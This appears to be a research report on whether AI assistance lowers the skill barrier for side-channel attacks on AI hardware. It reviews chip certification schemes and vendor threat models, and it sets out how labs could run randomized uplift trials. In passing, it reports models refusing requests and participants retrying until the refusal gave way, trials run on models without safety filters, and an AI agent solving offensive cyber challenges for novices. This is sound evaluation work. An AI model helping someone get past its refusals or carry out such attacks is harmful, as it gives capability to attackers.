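RAND's scale is a poor measure of individual skill, since an attacker's category also reflects money, staff and infrastructure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to research ideas and calls it "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes the protection likely to be needed against a chosen attacker. If AI allowed a small criminal group to do what once took a state, the feasibility estimates should change. But the scale can't detect that effect, so somebody would first have to measure it another way.

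| Scale | What it rates | AI hardware it suits best | Most points for expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcard | Effort to attack a chip | Keys and secure units inside AI chips | 13 |
| Security box | Effort, including access to the device | Edge computers in tamper-resistant cases | 11 |
| PSA Certified | Effort to attack a root of trust | Cameras, sensors and other connected devices | 9 |
| SESIP | Claimed security functions, tested against attacks | Edge devices built from several parts | 9 when PSA Certified's table applies |
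| RAND | Defences needed against a type of attacker | Data centres with valuable models | No points |

### What certificates on AI chips cover

Some AI hardware already has certificates, mostly for its cryptography. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has completed FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2. Corsec helped Nvidia through the process. The H100's certificate is number 5446, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026, so Nvidia probably received its certificate around then.

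FIPS validation covers the module that performs the cryptography. It doesn't test whether someone could recover a neural network's weights from the GPU's emissions. The side-channel tests in ISO/IEC 17825 are meant for Levels 3 and 4, so the H100's Level 2 certificate isn't evidence that even its cryptographic keys are protected against power analysis.

Other makers have similar certificates or have applied for them:

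- Qualcomm's Crypto Engine Core, a piece of hardware for encryption, received a Level 1 certificate in August 2026, according to atsec.
- A cryptographic module for Nvidia's Vera processor entered government review in September 2026, as sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records.
- sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists AMD's Versal chips and the hardware key store in Apple's processors among modules under test.

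*NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification*, from wolfSSL, describes a validation in progress for the Jetson Orin, the family of edge boards that includes one of BarraCUDA's targets. The validation covers wolfSSL's cryptographic software running on the board, so a certificate would not be evidence that the GPU had stopped leaking weights.

Nvidia also has a Common Criteria certificate for car software that keeps programs on the same computer separate. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) names SGS Brightsight as the lab. The sec-certs page *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* gives the certificate's level as EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.3, valid until February 2031. The security requirements listed there include access control and safe failure, but none cover protection against physical attack. The certificate isn't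 evidence about an AI chip, though the same lab could be well qualified to attack one.

The evaluation of the secure unit in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855 comes closer to what a side-channel study would need, but it left out the chip's AI features.

### Do makers promise protection against physical attack?

Confidential computing lets customers run programs on somebody else's machine without letting the owner read their data. The hardware first proves that it is genuine and running approved software. It then encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia says this protects a model's weights while the model is in use.

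*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the system should resist "basic physical attacks", such as a device placed between the GPU and the processor to record their traffic, but that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. It doesn't define the boundary between the two. Its section on side channels covers remote-management tools, a debugging port and performance counters, but doesn't mention power use or electromagnetic emissions, so power analysis seems to be out of scope.

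Encrypting the traffic wouldn't stop attacks like BarraCUDA. The GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, and those calculations produce the signals the attack measures. Nvidia's promise may still be reasonable for a guarded data centre.

AMD takes a similar position on its older 7-Series family of FPGAs. Its *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) responds to an attack that needs specialised laboratory equipment and access to the back of the bare chip. AMD considers such access outside the chip's threat model. It advises customers to keep the device physically secure and, where the risk is higher, to consider an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering. A product with such an enclosure would start to resemble the equipment that the security-box scale covers.

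AMD does claim protection against physical attackers for some newer chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported on 16 November that AMD advertises tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips with built-in defences against attacks through the back of the silicon. Earlier that year, AMD presented a threat model for "physical AI" systems at the Hot Chips conference. According to ServeTheHome, the memory protection in AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 chips includes countermeasures against differential power analysis, a statistical attack that uses power measurements.

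A lab could test those countermeasures much as it tests a smartcard, because they appear to protect encryption keys. Testing for leaks from the model itself would be harder to fit into a certification. Labs test the claims in the security target, so if a developer excludes sophisticated physical attacks, the lab has no claim about them to test.

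## How could a lab measure whether AI lowers the skill barrier?

A lab could give people of known skill the same device, let some of them use AI, and compare how far each group gets. Certification doesn't involve this comparison, but researchers in biology and cybersecurity have run trials like this, and a lab could copy much of their design. Those trials also show that hardly anyone may finish the task and that the AI models may be outdated before the results appear.

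### Rating an attack and testing people

A certification score estimates what an outsider would need to carry out the easiest attack on a product, without anyone observing an outsider try it. The score could therefore fall after a new AI tool appears even if no one has seen a less skilled person succeed.

A skill test uses real outsiders instead of an imagined one. Labs already have some of what they need to run one, and would have to take the rest from randomised controlled trials, which medical researchers use to test drugs.

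| | In certification | In a skill test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill levels | The lab decides what level the attack needs | The lab checks each participant's level before the trial |
| Samples | The lab gets special samples where it can justify them | Everyone gets the same type of device and the same access |
| Time | The lab estimates it for an outsider | The lab records it for each participant |
| Independent review | A certification body checks the lab's report | Reviewers judge the results without knowing who had AI |
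| Comparison group | None | People who do the same task without the AI tool |
| Assignment | The lab chooses its own staff | Chance decides who gets AI, within each skill level |
| Outcomes | The pass mark is fixed, but the lab can revise its test plan | The lab fixes the measures and the analysis before the trial starts |

A lab could use ENISA's definitions of "layman", "proficient" and "expert" as entry requirements for participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such definitions precise. This Amazon study examined whether a model helps people plan attacks with dangerous materials, and it set a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for most fields. Chemistry participants needed at least one college course but could not have finished a degree. For "proficient", a hardware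 lab could require participants to be able to run a standard bench from its manual but exclude anyone who has put a newly published attack into practice.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. They may be more motivated, or better programmers. Assigning people at random should roughly even out such differences between the groups if the trial is large enough.

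Fixing the outcomes in advance prevents researchers from measuring ten things and reporting only the one that changed. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that new claims meet a stricter statistical threshold, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. It also recommends reporting the size and uncertainty of each effect, as well as whether it passes the threshold.

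### A laboratory trial in which few people finished

The closest precedent for a hardware test is a biology trial, because its participants had to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in summer 2025 to complete tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff gave both groups goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

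Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual 6.6% rate without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

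Partial progress was more informative. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) is also consistent with no benefit. That estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

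A hardware test could easily have the same problem. If the lab recorded only whether each participant recovered the whole secret, an AI assistant that got beginners nine-tenths of the way there would appear useless.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41%. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had chosen correctly, which put the rate at 21% and made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had requested several materials and later used the wrong ones.

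The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Nobody could have found this out if the trial had kept only the final results. A hardware lab should therefore keep the AI conversations, the analysis code and the measurements, so that it can tell whether a participant failed because the assistant misled them or because they placed the probe badly.

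Experts also predicted the result poorly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast it. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual rate. The 17 virologists expected 40%, while forecasters with a strong record but no special knowledge of the field expected 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. But a lab makes a similar forecast when its specialists decide whether a "proficient" outsider could carry out an attack.

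### Tasks on a screen

AI helped novices far more in a study that needed no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

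The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Even so, the gap between its result and the laboratory trial's is large enough to matter for hardware. AI would probably help participants more in a test that gives them ready-made traces than in one where they have to take the measurements themselves. A lab would need to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

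The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial therefore measures what people get out of a model, which may be well below what it can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, even though everyone had received four hours of training in using language models. A hardware test could add a condition in which an agent does the analysis alone, to show how much of the model's ability the participants left unused.

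Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 527 participants, but asked them only to write plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with, and the model made a material difference in one of four fields. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades were themselves expert forecasts. A hardware lab can test success directly by letting participants attack a test device and checking whether the key they recover works.

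It would be risky to copy the part of their design in which some participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day of work. Someone who attacks the same device twice will also do better the second time. A lab that wants to test each person with and without AI needs two comparable devices, and half the participants should use AI first.

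### Cybersecurity and outdated models

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial on hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) sorted 157 people by skill and gave half of them AI models, as they report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The participants worked through three chains of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

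The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI seems to have given them enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started.

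Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not statistically significant. Counting only people who finished can hide part of AI's benefit. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the share of everyone in each group who had succeeded by each day. A hardware lab could plot the same share by the hour.

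The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed at least three more attempts. Hong and colleagues had used models without the usual safety filters. Both choices are reasonable. A test with filters measures what an ordinary customer could do now, while a test without them is closer to measuring what someone could do with a model whose safeguards had failed.

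RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which reports a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and models available that April. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that used no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now do what novices with 2025 chatbots could not.

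The retest had no novice participants, so that conclusion is an inference, but a fairly safe one when the agent does nearly all the work. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's latest models had also beaten the institute's hardest simulated network.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial, because otherwise the participants don't all get the same treatment. But this makes the result more likely to describe an obsolete model. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and helped run the laboratory trial, counted four new leading models released during that trial. It suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. A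 hardware lab could similarly rerun an agent on stored traces whenever a new model appeared, and repeat the trial with people less often.

### Contests and self-reports

Contests and surveys are quicker than trials, but they are weaker evidence. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. Aguirre and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern, with novices gaining most. The contest was bigger than their study, but it wasn't an experiment, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in many other ways.

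A case study can explain how AI helps somebody without showing how much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one skilled IT professional who was new to security contests and compared their results with those of other entrants. It suggests that AI provides structure and an overview early on, but nobody knows how the same person would have done without AI.

A lab also can't rely on participants' own estimates of how much AI helped them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. A lab should still ask participants,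 since their answers may show where they got stuck, but it shouldn't use those answers to measure uplift.

Familiarity with AI also makes it harder to find people for the comparison group. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer tools, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The original participants were an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these speedup estimates unreliable and probably too low.

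A hardware lab could avoid some of this by setting the tasks itself, keeping the sessions short and paying well. It would also have to stop the comparison group from secretly using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the participants' computers and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI to study.

### What the points would show

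Suppose a lab ran such a trial on the chip in the 26-point example from Thiebeauld's (2015) talk, *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*. In that example, an expert devises the attack in under a month and a proficient attacker repeats it in under a day. The slides don't mention AI, so the changes below are invented. Exploitation stays at 9 points throughout.

| What changes in identification | Identification | Total | Band |
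|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 26 | Moderate |
| Time falls from under a month to under a week | 16 | 25 | Moderate |
| Expertise falls from expert to proficient | 14 | 23 | Enhanced-basic |
| Both time and expertise fall | 13 | 22 | Enhanced-basic |
| Secrecy of the design falls from critical to restricted | 13 | 22 | Enhanced-basic |

If AI lets a proficient person devise the attack in under a week, the total falls to 22 and the product drops a band. If AI only makes the expert faster, the total is 25 and the band stays the same. The score is sensible in these two cases because it changes more when the attack requires less skill than when it only takes less time.

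But a lab can't tell from the total why it fell. The total would also be 22 if AI had changed nothing and the developer had begun sharing its design documents under non-disclosure agreements.

The separate entries for time, expertise and knowledge do show the cause, but they are coarse. Cutting the work from 29 days to eight doesn't change the score, because both count as under a month, yet cutting it from eight days to six lowers the score by one point. AI tools could therefore produce a large and consistent gain in speed in a trial without changing the score.

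Points also leave out how many people succeed. Suppose 40 proficient people attempt an attack without AI and two succeed, while another 40 attempt it with AI and 24 succeed. A lab that rates an attack "proficient" as soon as one proficient person manages it would give both groups the same rating, even though the success rate rose from 5% to 60%. The lab would therefore need to define the skill barrier in advance, for example as the lowest level at which at least half the participants succeed within the time allowed. By that definition, the barrier in this example would be above "proficient" without AI and no higher than "proficient" with it.

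The points are still worth publishing alongside the success rates, the times and the range of uncertainty. A chip maker may not know how to use an odds ratio, but will understand that an attack's rating has fallen from 26 points to 22.

### Finding enough participants

An obvious objection is that too few people know enough about side channels to fill a trial. The number required depends mostly on how big a difference the lab wants to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a common estimate of the number of people needed in each group is:

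n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, the lab needs about 80 people in each group, or about 130 with the stricter false-alarm threshold of 0.5%. To detect a rise from 20% to 60%, it needs about 20 in each group at the usual 5% threshold. The lab needs groups of this size for each skill level it wants to test separately.

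Trials of this size are feasible. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that the median study had 110 participants. METR says that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. It considers skilled organisers harder to find than money, and teams of experts harder to recruit than novices. But a lab would need only a few experts, to confirm that the device can be attacked at all. A fall in the skill barrier would show up among the less skilled participants, whom the lab could recruit from engineering courses.

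A lab can also give each person several tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, some with an AI agent and some without. That was enough to find a statistically significant benefit, but not to tell whether other people would benefit or whether the benefit was limited to certain fields. A small hardware trial would have the same weakness, because its result might depend on two or three unusually able participants. The lab should therefore describe each person's background. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording such details as fully as ethics rules allow and watching participants while they work.

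### When a script already contains the expertise

AI may well have little to add to exploitation, because a script already lets a less skilled person repeat the attack. In the 26-point example, the second attacker is already only proficient, so an assistant could lower the expertise score by at most 2 points, though it might also save time. AI could make a bigger difference in identification, where the attacker starts without a script. A trial should test the two phases separately, with different participants.

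The lab must also decide what written help the comparison group gets. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone in one task the published paper it was based on, and they think this reduced the measured benefit of AI. Hong and colleagues gave no instructions. If a hardware lab withheld a good public tutorial, it would credit the assistant with knowledge anyone could find. If it handed out a complete script, the assistant would have little left to explain. The fairest comparison group would probably have whatever a determined person could find on the internet without AI.

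### Separating the neural network from the assistant

The lab could use four groups, because a trial that compares "AI" with "no AI" can't show whether a neural network or an assistant did the work. The success rates in the table are invented.

| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional analysis tools | 10% | 20% |
| Machine-learning profiling tools | 30% | 60% |

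Here the assistant alone adds 10 percentage points and the profiling tools alone add 20, but together they add 50. This could happen if beginners can't use the profiling tools well until an assistant explains them. A simple trial would measure the 50-point gain without separating these effects.

A trial with four groups needs more participants, especially to measure how the two tools work together. The lab could save money by giving everyone the same recorded traces for this part of the trial and testing bench work separately. It would also have to stop the assistant from writing a neural network for the group meant to use conventional tools. The Efficient Attacker Framework sets fixed limits on traces and network settings, which could help keep the profiling tools comparable.

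### Easier devices

Test devices are often easier to attack than devices on sale, since the lab may have switched off protections or revealed secrets. Both groups get the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but the size of the uplift may not carry over to devices on sale. AI might help a lot with a well-documented development board and hardly at all with an undocumented accelerator in a sealed case. Hong and colleagues similarly note that, because they supplied the laboratory and materials for their trial, the results don't show that a novice could set up a working laboratory alone.

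A trial also can't detect AI's contribution if the task is so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that nobody does, because both groups then get the same results. RAND's harder challenges had this problem, and so did the laboratory trial, even though its designers had consulted experts and run pilot tests. A hardware lab should first try several devices with a small group, then choose at least two of different difficulty. If the uplift is much smaller on the harder device, the lab has some reason not to apply the result to products in use.

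For an attack on a model's weights, the lab would also have to decide beforehand how good a copy must be to count as a success. It could check a recovered cryptographic key against the device, so it wouldn't need the large panels of graders that Gupta and colleagues used.

### Results that could help attackers

A successful trial would produce working attacks, written so that less skilled people could follow them. The participants' conversations with an assistant could be as sensitive as a lab's script, since they might contain the same instructions and explanations of every mistake. The headline result alone could show criminals which kind of tool is worth trying.

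Labs already have rules for such material. Under ENISA's guide, other organisations may see a developer's sensitive or critical information only if they strictly need to know it, and only under a specific contract. Reviewers can normally see Critical+ information only at the developer's premises, and the developer must consult the certification body before sharing it with outsiders.

Labs and certification bodies that work at the EUCC's "high" grade need authorisation, which includes a check that they can protect confidential data. When a certified chip becomes part of a larger product, the lab testing that product gets a special report on the chip, and the certification scheme controls who may have that report. The same arrangements could cover a trial's scripts, traces and conversations. What participants remember is harder to control than documents, which is a good reason to use a purpose-built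 or retired device that protects nothing of value.

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers didn't expect to publish three, because of security or commercial concerns. Published studies often leave out details of their methods, which makes their results hard to check or compare.

Gupta and colleagues published a good deal about their laboratory trial. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security first assessed the risks and approved publication, and Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards and tested it again before the results came out. A hardware lab could likewise warn the device's maker first, then publish the entry requirements, the number of participants, the AI versions, and the success rates and times for each skill level. It could withhold the device's name and everything that explains how the attack works.
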